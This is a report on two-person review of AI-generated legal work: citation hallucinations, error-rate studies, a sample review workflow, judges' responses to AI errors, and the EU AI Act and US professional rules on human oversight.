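# Two-person ("four-eyes") checks of AI recommendations in high-risk legal work

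## What a two-person check is and which legal work it is meant for

A two-person check, or four-eyes check, is a rule that an output may be used only after two people have reviewed it, one after the other, and both have approved it. Here the output is an AI recommendation, meaning anything an AI system produces that a legal decision or document may rest on, such as a citation, a summary of testimony, a proposed match to a suspect's face, or a draft ruling. Each reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is approving a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is rejecting a correct one. A miss is usually more serious, because a false citation can reach a judge, while a false alarm usually means only that someone has to look at the source again.

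Two-person checks are much older than AI. Banks require two employees to open a vault or release a large payment, auditors look for a similar division of duties in a company's accounts, and armed forces forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Such rules are meant to prevent misconduct and catch honest mistakes, which require different arrangements. A witness can guard against theft without understanding what is in the vault, but catching a mistake requires someone who checks the work and is able to recognise the mistake. Advice on AI in law is about honest mistakes, since the usual problem is a lawyer who trusted a false citation.

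In 2025, Enterprise AI World's *The Law's Human Guardrails in the AI Era* urged legal organisations to adopt "four-eyes" protocols, with two-person verification of AI recommendations in "high-risk areas". The recommendation is one line in a list, and neither phrase is defined. *Security for Legal SaaS*, on the personal website yuch85, lists the four-eyes principle as one of several review patterns, alongside approval queues and automatic escalation to senior staff. Direct trials of two lawyers checking AI output appear to be scarce, so the case for the rule relies heavily on evidence from other fields.

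"Human review" is a looser term than "two-person check", and GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* argues that it can conceal several different safeguards. It can mean one lawyer checking AI output, in which case an error gets through if that lawyer misses it. It can also mean a supervisor's signature. The signer often has a nondelegable duty, which means they remain responsible whoever did the work, but the signature does not show that they opened the sources. Joanna Goodman reported in the UK's *Law Gazette* in June 2026 that the lawyers responsible for an insolvency case at the law firm Pinsent Masons did not know that a junior associate had used AI to prepare the application. A two-person check also differs from a panel of judges, whose members hear argument and decide a question together, because its reviewers compare an output with its sources and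 either of them can stop it.

### Independent, blind and primed checks

Suppose an AI-drafted brief states that an employer must give notice before dismissing a worker, and cites page 105 of an appeal court's opinion. The first reviewer reads the page, decides that it supports the statement and puts a tick in the margin. The check is independent if the second reviewer also reads page 105, without relying on the first reviewer's work. It is also blind if she works from a clean copy and does not know what the first reviewer concluded. It is primed if she sees the tick before forming her own view. A primed check can still be independent, because she may still read the page carefully. If she only confirms that every citation has a tick, she checks her colleague's diligence but not whether the opinion supports the statement.

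In a blind check, a reviewer can't see the other reviewer's verdict. "Blind" also commonly means that reviewers don't know whose work they are judging. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, an October 2025 test of legal research tools, at least two evaluators, all lawyers or law librarians, scored each answer without knowing which product or person had written it.

### Which legal work counts as high-risk

In this report, legal work is high-risk if an error can make someone lose their liberty, legal status, a claim or a large sum of money, or is hard to reverse. The EU's AI Act has its own legal category called "high-risk". Enterprise AI World comes closest to offering a measure of risk. It suggests sorting AI applications by their potential harm to client interests. This is too narrow for public bodies, because a suspect or an asylum seeker is not the client of the official who uses the tool.

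Court filings qualify for a two-person check because a false authority can defeat an argument and bring sanctions on the lawyer. Draft rulings qualify because an error in them takes on the force of a court order and may require an appeal to undo. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) notes that documented AI errors already include some in judges' own orders. A false match can get the wrong person arrested. An asylum refusal based on misreported testimony can send someone back to danger, and a later correction may come too late.

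A missed deadline can end a sound claim, even though deadlines look like clerical matters. *Hallucination‐Free* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) records an AI answer that relied on a nonexistent paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules. According to the answer, that paragraph made deadlines "jurisdictional", which roughly means that a court has no power to excuse lateness. A 2004 Supreme Court decision makes it doubtful that the deadlines are jurisdictional.

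Large transactions carry a further risk because nobody hostile reads the document. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman that an opponent in court tends to expose an invented case, but a mistake in a contract stays hidden until something goes wrong and the contract is scrutinized. A second reviewer may therefore be more useful on a contract than on a brief of the same value.

### The errors a reviewer has to catch

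The best-known AI error is the hallucination, invented content such as a case or quotation that does not exist. Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, because a database lookup usually shows whether a case exists. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A variant needs slightly more attention, because the citation leads to a real case and the reviewer has to notice that it is the wrong one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a filing that attached the name of a Pennsylvania case to the database number of an unrelated New York decision.

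A false quotation takes longer to check because the reviewer must search the full text of the opinion for the exact words. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces one from a real filing, which cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a sentence about the "nondelegable" duty to supervise that appears nowhere in the opinion. Such errors can also enter late in drafting, so an earlier check would miss them. According to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026), two partners at a Maryland firm told a federal judge that they had researched their cases in Westlaw, a commercial database, and that an AI system introduced the errors while editing the briefs.

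A real case that does not support the point is harder still to check. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* calls answers with this defect "misgrounded". Demir counts it in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker of AI errors. The reviewer has to read and understand the opinion, because a case on the right topic may still not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) frames the test as whether the authority justifies the claim given the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings. A decision that a higher court has since overturned fails on date, even if its wording fits the claim.

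Verma measured how much harder the checking gets, at least for machines. He took real citations and either substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number within the right case. Fourteen configurations of AI models caught 93–100% of the substituted cases, but 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They missed wrong pages because those pages dealt with the right subject. The evidence on people is thinner. Three legal analysts judged 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs, and their answers matched the intended ones 88% and 84% of the time, respectively. Some of the mismatches may be faults in the test, but competent readers do not always agree on whether a page supports a sentence.

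A reviewer who verifies every citation in a memo will not find a controlling decision that the memo leaves out. To find it, she has to do her own search from scratch. Summaries raise the same problem. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), on summaries of sworn testimony taken before trial, treats errors as inherent in the technology and focuses on alerting the reader to omissions and unsupported claims.

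Some AI errors are judgments that look sound but are wrong. Goodman quotes David Howorth of the contract-software company Avvoka, who describes a real, plausible clause that is incorrect for the matter at hand. Hicks reports a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such errors can't be caught by checking a database. Hicks's answer is review by a lawyer who knows the client and the case. This complicates the choice of second reviewer, because an outsider to the matter can check quotations with fresh eyes but is poorly placed to see that a concession was a mistake.

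### How often legal AI tools err

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys the published evaluations and finds that they appear slowly and measure different tasks. There is therefore no single error rate, and each figure needs to be reported with the task it applies to.

The best data on how the rate of invented citations has changed comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that was fictitious or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have about a 31% chance of containing at least one such error at the 1.23% rate, and about an 87% chance at the 6.57% rate. In practice errors probably cluster, which would make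 both chances lower. The count also leaves out real cases cited for points they do not support.

Demir's October 2026 experiment comes closer to that subtler error. It gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, the right holding was missing and the correct response was "none". Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38–86% of those items. These were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the range does not describe the best tools available. Reviewers should still expect models to supply the nearest authority when the right one is absent.

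On research questions, the tools in the VLAIR study gave accurate answers 78–81% of the time. Lawyers working without generative AI had a lower weighted score overall, 69% against 74–78% for the products, partly because they wrote shorter answers. The leading vendors were absent, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out, so the result covers a limited part of the market. It is still useful because the person checking can make mistakes at the same task. In August 2026, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* applied a stricter standard. The best model earned 90.58% with partial credit, but only 55.29% of its answers were right in every required element.

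The gap widens on longer work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) sets 120 tasks in which a model must produce a finished legal document from a file of materials. In November 2026 the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.30% of the individual criteria and passed 27.08% of the tasks in full. Two AI models did the grading, and a failed criterion is not always a serious error. Even so, the results suggest that most AI-drafted documents a reviewer now sees will be almost entirely right but have at least one deficiency.

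In a 2024 Stanford study, Magesh and colleagues found that LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's answered 42%. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study very good but now outdated, and argues that citing it against the vendors in 2026 is foolish. The Daily Record was still quoting the study's figures in August 2026.

### Automation bias and social loafing

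Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may approve a false citation because the tool supplied it, or fail to look for a case because the tool did not mention it. Polished prose and sales assurances encourage this. LLRX quotes an attorney who had heard horror stories about invented cases but adopted a drafting tool after learning about its safeguards in the vendor's training sessions. Warnings are a weak remedy. In the Pinsent Masons matter, Goodman writes, the chat transcript showed repeated reminders from the tool to check citations against authoritative sources. Lawyers also use AI despite their concerns. Legal Cheek's *Hallucinations top lawyers’ AI worry list, research finds* (2026) describes a LexisNexis survey of 543 UK legal professionals in which 83% were concerned about lawyers relying on false AI output, 94% used AI for legal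 work and one in ten called themselves dependent on it. The particular danger for a two-person check is that both reviewers read the same persuasive text. They may then make correlated misses, meaning that both miss the same items more often than chance would produce.

Social loafing is putting in less effort because someone else shares the task, and it happens even without AI. The first reviewer skims because a colleague will look later, the second because a colleague has already looked, and the file records two approvals. Honest, hardworking reviewers can do this too. With forty citations to read and a filing due that evening, each can reasonably think that a quick look is enough because of the other's work. A blind check only partly protects against this, because it hides the first reviewer's verdict but the second reviewer still knows there was a first.

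## How a two-person check runs, from AI output to sign-off

One remedy for loafing is to make each reviewer write down the sentence in the source that supports each citation. The reviewer has to open the source to find it, and colleagues can later see what the reviewer relied on. A full procedure also needs rules about which version people check and who can stop it. Published protocols tend to cover only a few of these points, so a firm that wants a full procedure has to put one together itself.

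Suppose an AI tool finishes drafting an emergency motion at 9:00 a.m. The motion asks a court to halt a client's deportation, scheduled for the next morning. It cites 30 authorities and is due by 5:00 p.m. If each authority takes six minutes to check, each reviewer needs three hours, and the day could run like this:

| Time | Step | Error it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A partner decides that the motion needs two reviewers | A high-risk document going out on one person's word |
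| 9:05 | The drafter marks the text that came from AI | AI text passing as a colleague's work |
| 9:15 | The first reviewer opens all 30 sources | Invented cases, false quotations, unsupported points |
| 9:15 | The second reviewer researches the question without seeing the draft | Omission of a controlling decision |
| 12:15 | The drafter corrects the text and freezes it | The wrong version reaching the second reviewer or the court |
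| 12:45 | The second reviewer checks all 30 authorities from the sources | The first reviewer's misses |
| 3:45 | The reviewers settle disagreements | Someone dropping a sound objection to save time |
| 4:15 | Both reviewers recheck changed passages and sign | Late edits, and signatures without a check |
| 4:45 | The drafter files the motion and closes the log | Losing track of who checked which version |

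### The steps in detail

The partner should base the decision on how an error could harm the client, because a document's type is a poor guide. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* describes sanctions over two routine motions in litigation about Alabama's prison conditions, one for permission to question a prisoner under oath and the other for answers to written questions. A firm that reserved two reviewers for major briefs would not have assigned them to either motion. The tool's confidence is no reason to skip review either. Security for Legal SaaS's *Governed Writes and Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) would allow a faster route for high-confidence outputs but still require a person to look at them.

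Marking AI text shows reviewers where invented material is most likely, but it relies on the drafter being honest about using AI. It can also make unmarked text look safer than it is. CloudLex, a legal software vendor, describes a lawyer who told a court that all the research for a faulty brief was manual. The lawyer had mistakenly merged a working document of excerpts, summaries and paraphrases into the final text. Both reviewers of the deportation motion therefore check all 30 authorities, marked or not.

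For each authority, the first reviewer checks that the case exists, searches the opinion for any quoted words, reads the cited page and looks for later decisions that overturned it. He finds that authority 7 does not exist and that a quotation attributed to authority 12 is false. He passes authority 19, a real deportation case. Meanwhile the second reviewer, who knows the legal question but has not seen the draft, does her own search. If she finds a controlling decision that the motion leaves out, the drafter can add it before the text is final.

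The drafter then replaces authority 7, deletes the false quotation and saves a numbered, read-only version. Software can compute a hash of that file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character, so the person filing can confirm it is the version the reviewers checked. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes lawyers who blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier version of a brief with fabricated citations. The court said that filing attorneys must read the cases they cite and review their subordinates' work, and it ordered the lawyers and their firms to pay the other side's fees for dealing with the errors. Security for Legal SaaS recommends a stronger safeguard, software that keeps every AI output in draft and blocks its release until an approval is recorded.

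The second reviewer works from a clean copy of the frozen text. At authority 19, she reads the paragraphs around the cited sentence and sees that the judge was summarising the losing side's argument. The first reviewer disagrees because the sentence, read alone, supports the motion. Each can use their notes to point to the words they relied on. If they still disagree, a third lawyer who knows the field decides, or the drafter removes the citation. With an hour left, removal is the sensible default, but someone must then reread the argument to see whether it holds without the citation.

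Both reviewers now check everything that changed after they first read it, including the replacement for authority 7, which the first reviewer has not yet seen. They then sign for the work they did. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* describes a Louisiana case in which two firms signed a brief with invented citations, although the lawyer who received the draft was travelling without phone service and did not review it. A sign-off is more useful if it states what the reviewer did and did not check, for example that they read the cited pages of all 30 authorities but did not verify the client's account of events.

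The log records who reviewed which version, when, and what they changed. It can also show that a review was too quick to be real. Security for Legal SaaS cites a 2024 argument in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that a professional who approves 200 outputs in 15 minutes (4.5 seconds each) without opening any should be as liable as someone who did no checking.

### The main design choices

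A blind check is the better default for finding errors, because the second reviewer cannot rely on the first reviewer's verdicts if she has not seen them. A primed check saves time, because his notes let her concentrate on the citations he found difficult. A firm can get some of both benefits if she records her own verdicts before opening his notes. Experiments are needed to measure how much blinding improves detection, but in this example it requires only a clean copy.

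The reviewers could also work in parallel on the original draft, which would save about three hours. If the draft had arrived at noon, the six hours of reading in sequence would have run past the deadline, but a parallel check would still have fitted. Comparing the reviewers' separate lists of errors shows how often each misses something the other finds. But both spend time on the same obvious errors, and neither sees the corrected text unless the firm adds a final check. The second reviewer would also lose the morning she spent on her own research.

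A senior reviewer brings knowledge but can discourage disagreement. A junior lawyer may hesitate to reject a citation that a partner has approved, and a busy partner may trust a careful junior and skip the sources. Two peers avoid some of these problems, provided both know the field. Security for Legal SaaS does not count a junior associate's review of a complex derivatives clause as meaningful oversight. For the deportation motion, a reasonable pair would be two experienced immigration lawyers, one who knows the client and one from outside the case team who can read the motion afresh.

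Checking a sample saves effort but protects a single document poorly. If one of the 30 authorities is false and the second reviewer checks ten at random, she has a one-in-three chance of looking at the false one. If three are false, she has about a 72% chance of looking at one or more of them, but she will probably not look at all three. A motion that could decide whether someone is deported therefore needs all 30 checked. Sampling is better suited to testing the first reviewer's work across many documents, with a full check whenever the sample turns up an error.

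Each reviewer must be able to block the filing; otherwise the second approval is only advice. A firm may still let a senior lawyer override an objection, but that lawyer should give written reasons and sign the decision. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a form and a phone call, tired reviewers will tend to approve.

Any change to a checked passage should cancel both approvals for that passage, including a stylistic edit made by AI. Comparison software can show the reviewers what changed so they don't have to start again. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes a filing at the law firm Buchalter in which false cases appeared after an associate used AI to polish the prose.

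### Judge Wingate's second clerk and Judge Neals's ban

The clearest published example of a two-person rule adopted after an AI error comes from Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi. On July 20, 2025, his court issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term block until a fuller hearing) against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. The order named plaintiffs who were not in the case and misquoted the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025), which relayed a local newspaper's report.

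Wingate (2025) explained the error in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office. A law clerk, a lawyer who researches and drafts for a judge, had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. His chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, but this early draft went onto the docket, the official case record, without them. He now requires a second law clerk to review every draft opinion, order and memorandum independently before it reaches him. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

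Printing the cases is a simple and effective safeguard, because nobody can print a case that does not exist. It also gives the judge the sources, though it does not show that anyone read them. It is unclear from the letter whether the second clerk sees the first clerk's notes. The second clerk reviews the draft before it reaches Wingate, so would miss anything he adds later unless the draft goes back. Judges can introduce AI errors themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an Oklahoma judge who used ChatGPT for research and drafted an order citing two nonexistent cases.

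On July 23, Wingate replaced the faulty order, but the new version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed 1974 appeal decision that does not exist. The newspaper reported this within days. Wingate's August 2025 injunction nevertheless incorporated the corrected order by reference, including the citation to the nonexistent case, according to the appeal opinion reproduced in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026).

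Wingate wrote that he had adopted the new measures "immediately", but gave no date. If they were in force by August, the printing rule may have covered cases cited in the injunction itself but not those in the order it adopted. If they came later, the injunction can't show whether they work. Either way, reviewers have to check any earlier text that a new document relies on, and give a correction the same check as an original.

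On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, overturned the injunction and sent the case to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). It did so partly because of the AI errors and partly because the panel found the legal analysis badly wrong. A passage quoted in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) criticises Wingate for cutting the false facts without explaining why the order still stood. A reviewer can create the same problem by deleting a citation but keeping the argument that depended on it.

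The dispute also shows why a log should keep withdrawn versions. Wingate removed the original order from public view and dated its replacement July 20, although he filed it three days later. State lawyers objected that the appeal court would need a complete record, News From The States reported. Wingate refused to restore the order, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He explained in his letter that people might cite a flawed order, which is a fair reason. A version clearly labelled as withdrawn would have met both concerns.

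Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, responded differently to a similar failure. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, and that his chambers released an early draft of the opinion by mistake on June 30, 2025. He withdrew the opinion after defence counsel pointed out errors. His chambers already banned generative AI for legal research and drafting, but he had told staff only orally. He put the ban in writing and said he had strengthened his "multi-level opinion review policy", but did not say how many people read a draft or whether they open the sources.

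A ban is meant to keep AI errors out of a draft, while a second clerk can catch errors from any source, including human fatigue. Neals's earlier ban failed because the intern broke it without telling anyone. The written ban is clearer but makes concealed use no easier to spot, so his chambers still depend on review. The ban also doesn't keep AI out of the review. Both judges noted that their citation-checking software contains AI and that clerks are supposed to verify its results. Some judges and law professors quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) objected to the ban, arguing that courts have more to gain by embracing the technology.

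Both chambers already had several levels of review, but in each case a draft reached the docket without going through them, a problem neither judge's letter fully addresses. Adding another reviewer does not help if staff can still file an unreviewed draft. A lock that prevents docketing until two named people have approved the exact version being filed would have stopped both releases, at least if the approvers had opened the sources.

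The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* states that both judges have implemented corrective measures, but the evidence is the judges' own letters, and neither includes a log or an audit showing whether staff follow the new rules. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described interim national guidance advising people who use AI to "independently verify" its output. That appears to mean verifying it independently of the tool, since the office mentions no second reviewer. The office also said it does not systematically track official action over AI errors in court filings.

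### Legal opinions, firm policies and promises to courts

Law firms have long used a two-person check for formal legal opinions, which are letters stating, for example, that a borrower has authority to take a loan and that the loan documents are enforceable. FitzGibbon and Glazer (1991) describe these letters as assurance that a deal works legally. Under second-partner review, a partner who did not prepare the letter must approve it before the firm sends it. Firms do this to protect themselves, because the recipient, though usually not a client, may sue the firm for negligent misrepresentation if the letter is wrong.

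Willis (2025) reports on a 2019 survey of about 300 US firms. Most had procedures for opinion letters, and firms often gave responsibilities to a committee of lawyers. The survey is good evidence that formal review is an established practice, but it covered policies, so it cannot show how carefully the reviewers read. Willis also explains that a list of the documents a firm examined does not limit the scope of its review unless the letter expressly says so. It would help for an AI sign-off to be equally precise about the scope of review.

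A closer parallel to the deportation motion is an emergency motion with AI errors that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a New York bankruptcy court. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reproduces part of the firm's apology. The firm had two required training modules and a manual telling lawyers to verify everything, but it admitted that its staff did not follow the AI policy. Its separate citation review also missed the errors, and the firm listed roughly 40 corrections across several documents. Traditionally, according to Above the Law, a junior lawyer prints and checks every case, and then a mid-level lawyer does the same. The apology does not establish that two people did this for the motion. According to PYMNTS, opposing counsel found the errors.

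After such failures, firms have mostly promised courts better checks by one lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces the measures that Lennon Murphy & Phillips described to a judge. The firm's lawyers must compare every citation and quotation with Westlaw, Lexis or a court website, and certify before filing that they did so. These measures cover the first reviewer's work well but do not mention a second person. JD Supra's *The Perils of Blind Faith in Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns a $60,000 sanction, describes a firm that offered retraining and unspecified "preventative measures". Buchalter pledged, among other steps, to educate its lawyers, and the judge accepted its response without formal sanctions. CloudLex describes an exception, a filing that promised a secondary review of briefs. None of these promises shows what the firms did afterwards.

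The case of the large US firm Gordon Rees suggests that a promise to control AI use may guarantee little. The firm told an Alabama bankruptcy court that it had adopted an AI policy in June 2023, updated it in July 2025 and taken further steps after learning that it might face sanctions (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (Patrice, 2026) reports that by February 2026 another opponent was accusing the firm of filing a brief full of AI errors. Patrice noted that some of the disputed citations might be debatable rather than false, so the accusation does not prove that the firm's lawyers ignored the new measures. A log of who opened which source, and when, would have let the firm show whether they had followed them.

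## Where law and professional rules require two people, and where one is enough

Judge Wingate chose to add a second clerk; no general rule requires US federal judges to have two people check AI output. The EU's AI Act requires a two-person check only for systems that identify people by their faces, voices or other physical traits. Rules for lawyers in the United States, England and Australia make individual lawyers responsible for what they file and do not require a second person to check it.

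### The EU rule, clause by clause

The two-person rule is in the fifth paragraph of Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using a covered system may act on an identification only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's developer must support this check by building safeguards into the software or specifying measures for the user. For example, a developer could lock a match until two people have logged in and approved it.

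The rule covers only remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system falls into this category if its purpose is to establish who someone is, it works without that person's active involvement, and it compares their biometric data with a database. A system that runs a burglar's face from private security footage through a database meets all three conditions. A passport gate that checks a traveller's face against her passport photo does not, because it only confirms that she is who she claims to be, but it does qualify if it also compares her face with a criminal database.

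A fingerprint left at a crime scene counts as remote because its owner takes no part in the search. A photograph that police take of a suspect in custody is not considered remote, because the Commission treats the suspect as actively involved, although someone under arrest has little choice. The two-person rule would therefore not apply to the custody photograph, even though a false match from it could do just as much damage.

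The rule can also apply to private legal work. An investigator helping a law firm might use software that compares a photo of an unknown witness with a database of internet pictures. The draft guidelines list this kind of system as high-risk, so two people would have to confirm the match before the firm acted on it, assuming data protection law allowed the search at all.

Both checks must come before any "action or decision" based on the match. Arresting someone or banning them from a stadium clearly counts. Asking a neighbour about the matched person is a less clear case. But "action" is broad enough to include it, and a wrong name can already do harm at that stage, so the cautious course is to finish both checks before anyone uses the name.

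*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that Article 26(2) requires competence, training, authority and support for human oversight generally, so these requirements are not limited to two-person checks. Authority may matter most for the second reviewer, who may be junior to the first and must be able to stop an arrest without asking permission.

### Whether "separately" means blind

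The Act does not define "separately". It most naturally means that each person must do their own verification, so a joint session or a supervisor's countersignature would not be enough. On this reading the check must be independent, but the wording does not require it to be blind.

Recital 73 supports this looser reading. Recitals are explanations at the start of an EU law that guide its interpretation but are not themselves binding. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the system's operator. It could be enough for the system to log each verification automatically, and the requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays". An officer could therefore run a search, approve the top result and pass it to a colleague, who sees the approval and adds her own. The log would contain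 two names and two times but would not show whether the colleague had compared the faces.

A court could also read the rule more strictly and require both reviewers to actually check the match. The recital bases the rule on the serious consequences of a wrong match, and a second approval that copies the first does little to prevent one. Requiring the reviewers to work without seeing each other's verdicts would be a bigger step, since neither the article nor the recital mentions it.

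An organisation that wants a blind check will therefore probably have to adopt one voluntarily. Both reviewers would still know which person the system had suggested, so automation bias could mislead them both. Hiding the system's similarity score might reduce that risk.

### What the exception leaves of the rule

The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. That judgment has to come from the law, so a police force cannot decide for itself that one officer is enough, even when it is busy. But Article 14 does not specify how narrow the law must be or what evidence must support it, so a country might try to exempt all its police searches with one broad provision.

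If a country used the exception fully, the police could investigate a spectator identified from stadium footage after only one officer had checked the match, while a company would need two people to confirm the match before banning him for the same incident. Police have already arrested innocent people after false face matches, so the exception is available where errors can do the most harm.

Police would still face other limits. Article 26(10) forbids them to make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded material. For some searches for a suspect, it also requires them to get authorisation from a court or from another authority whose decision a court can review. According to the European Commission, authorisation is meant to ensure that the search is strictly necessary, which the police force must assess in each case. Whether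 a match is correct is a separate question. Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, even though a false match at that stage can bring an innocent person into the case.

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) describes most of the Act's oversight duties as variable, partly because the organisations bound by them judge what is proportionate, and warns that this could weaken human control. The two-person rule looks firmer because it sets a fixed number, but its exception for police and border agencies also depends on proportionality.

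### When the rule takes effect

No organisation has to follow the two-person rule yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 without changing its wording. The new date covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards, which companies can use to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard came out that month and the rest were still in development.

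Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private operator that keeps an old system unchanged may therefore never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. This deadline appears in a provision about older systems, although Cooley describes it as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general. A police force that starts using a newly marketed system in 2028 would therefore probably have to comply at once.

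The Commission may also clarify what "separately" means before the rule applies. The amended Act requires it to issue guidelines on putting Article 14 into practice, and the draft on classification mentions further guidance being prepared during 2026.

### AI that helps judges and AI that helps lawyers

Other AI used in the justice system can be high-risk without needing two reviewers. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, classify a system that drafts judgments from the case file as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it. It does not set a minimum number of people for such a system, so one competent person can be enough.

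A developer cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a human to review the output. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Human involvement can matter indirectly, if it helps to show that the system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. A court's high-risk drafting system stays in that category even if a second reviewer makes it safer.

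| Use of AI | Status under the draft guidelines | People the Act requires to check the output |
|---|---|---|
| A company identifies someone from security footage | High-risk | Two |
| Police identify someone from security footage | High-risk | Two, unless EU or national law makes an exception |
| A judge uses a system that drafts judgments | High-risk | No set number |
| A lawyer uses a tool to prepare a court filing | Outside the category for AI in justice | None, though professional duties apply |
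| A court transcribes a hearing | Outside the category for AI in justice | None |

Lawyers' tools fall outside the category because lawyers act for their clients and not on behalf of the court. The transcription example is harder to accept, because a judge who reads a transcript with a missing "not" could reach the wrong result. The Commission recognises that transcript errors can affect fundamental rights, but treats transcription as technical work that does not help a judge interpret facts or law.

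The draft guidelines also allow AI to serve as an extra checker. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out facts the draft does not address can avoid high-risk status, provided it does not suggest how to resolve them. It could alert a judge to an omission that a reviewer checking only the draft's citations would miss.

### Lawyers' duties in the United States

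Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every motion filed for a client in a US federal civil case. By presenting the motion to the court, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who presents a brief without checking that its cases exist would struggle to show that they made a reasonable inquiry.

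In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that signers cannot delegate this duty to a trusted subordinate or partner, because by signing, they represent that they have applied their own judgment to decide that the document is sound. Since a 1993 amendment, the firm is usually jointly responsible for a violation, but the signer's individual duty remains.

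If two colleagues approve the deportation motion and a third lawyer signs it, the signer still has to make their own inquiry. A two-person check is therefore more efficient if the signer is one of the two reviewers.

The American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, writes model ethics rules that states adapt and enforce. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies them to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. But lawyers must review AI output, including citations, and correct errors before submitting anything to a court.

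The opinion uses "independent" verification to mean checking the output without relying on the tool, which does not require a second lawyer. *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes the ABA's position that "regardless of the level of review the lawyer selects, the lawyer is fully responsible".

The ABA's supervision rules come closer to requiring a second person. Under Model Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures for following the ethics rules, and a lawyer who directly supervises another must make similar efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 sets comparable duties for the work of nonlawyer assistants. A partner may be able to meet these duties with training, clear policies and spot checks, without rereading every citation. Two lawyers can therefore face consequences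 over one brief even though no rule required both to check it. In cases such as *Lexos* and *Del Biaggio*, courts have applied lawyers' duties to AI errors that several people missed.

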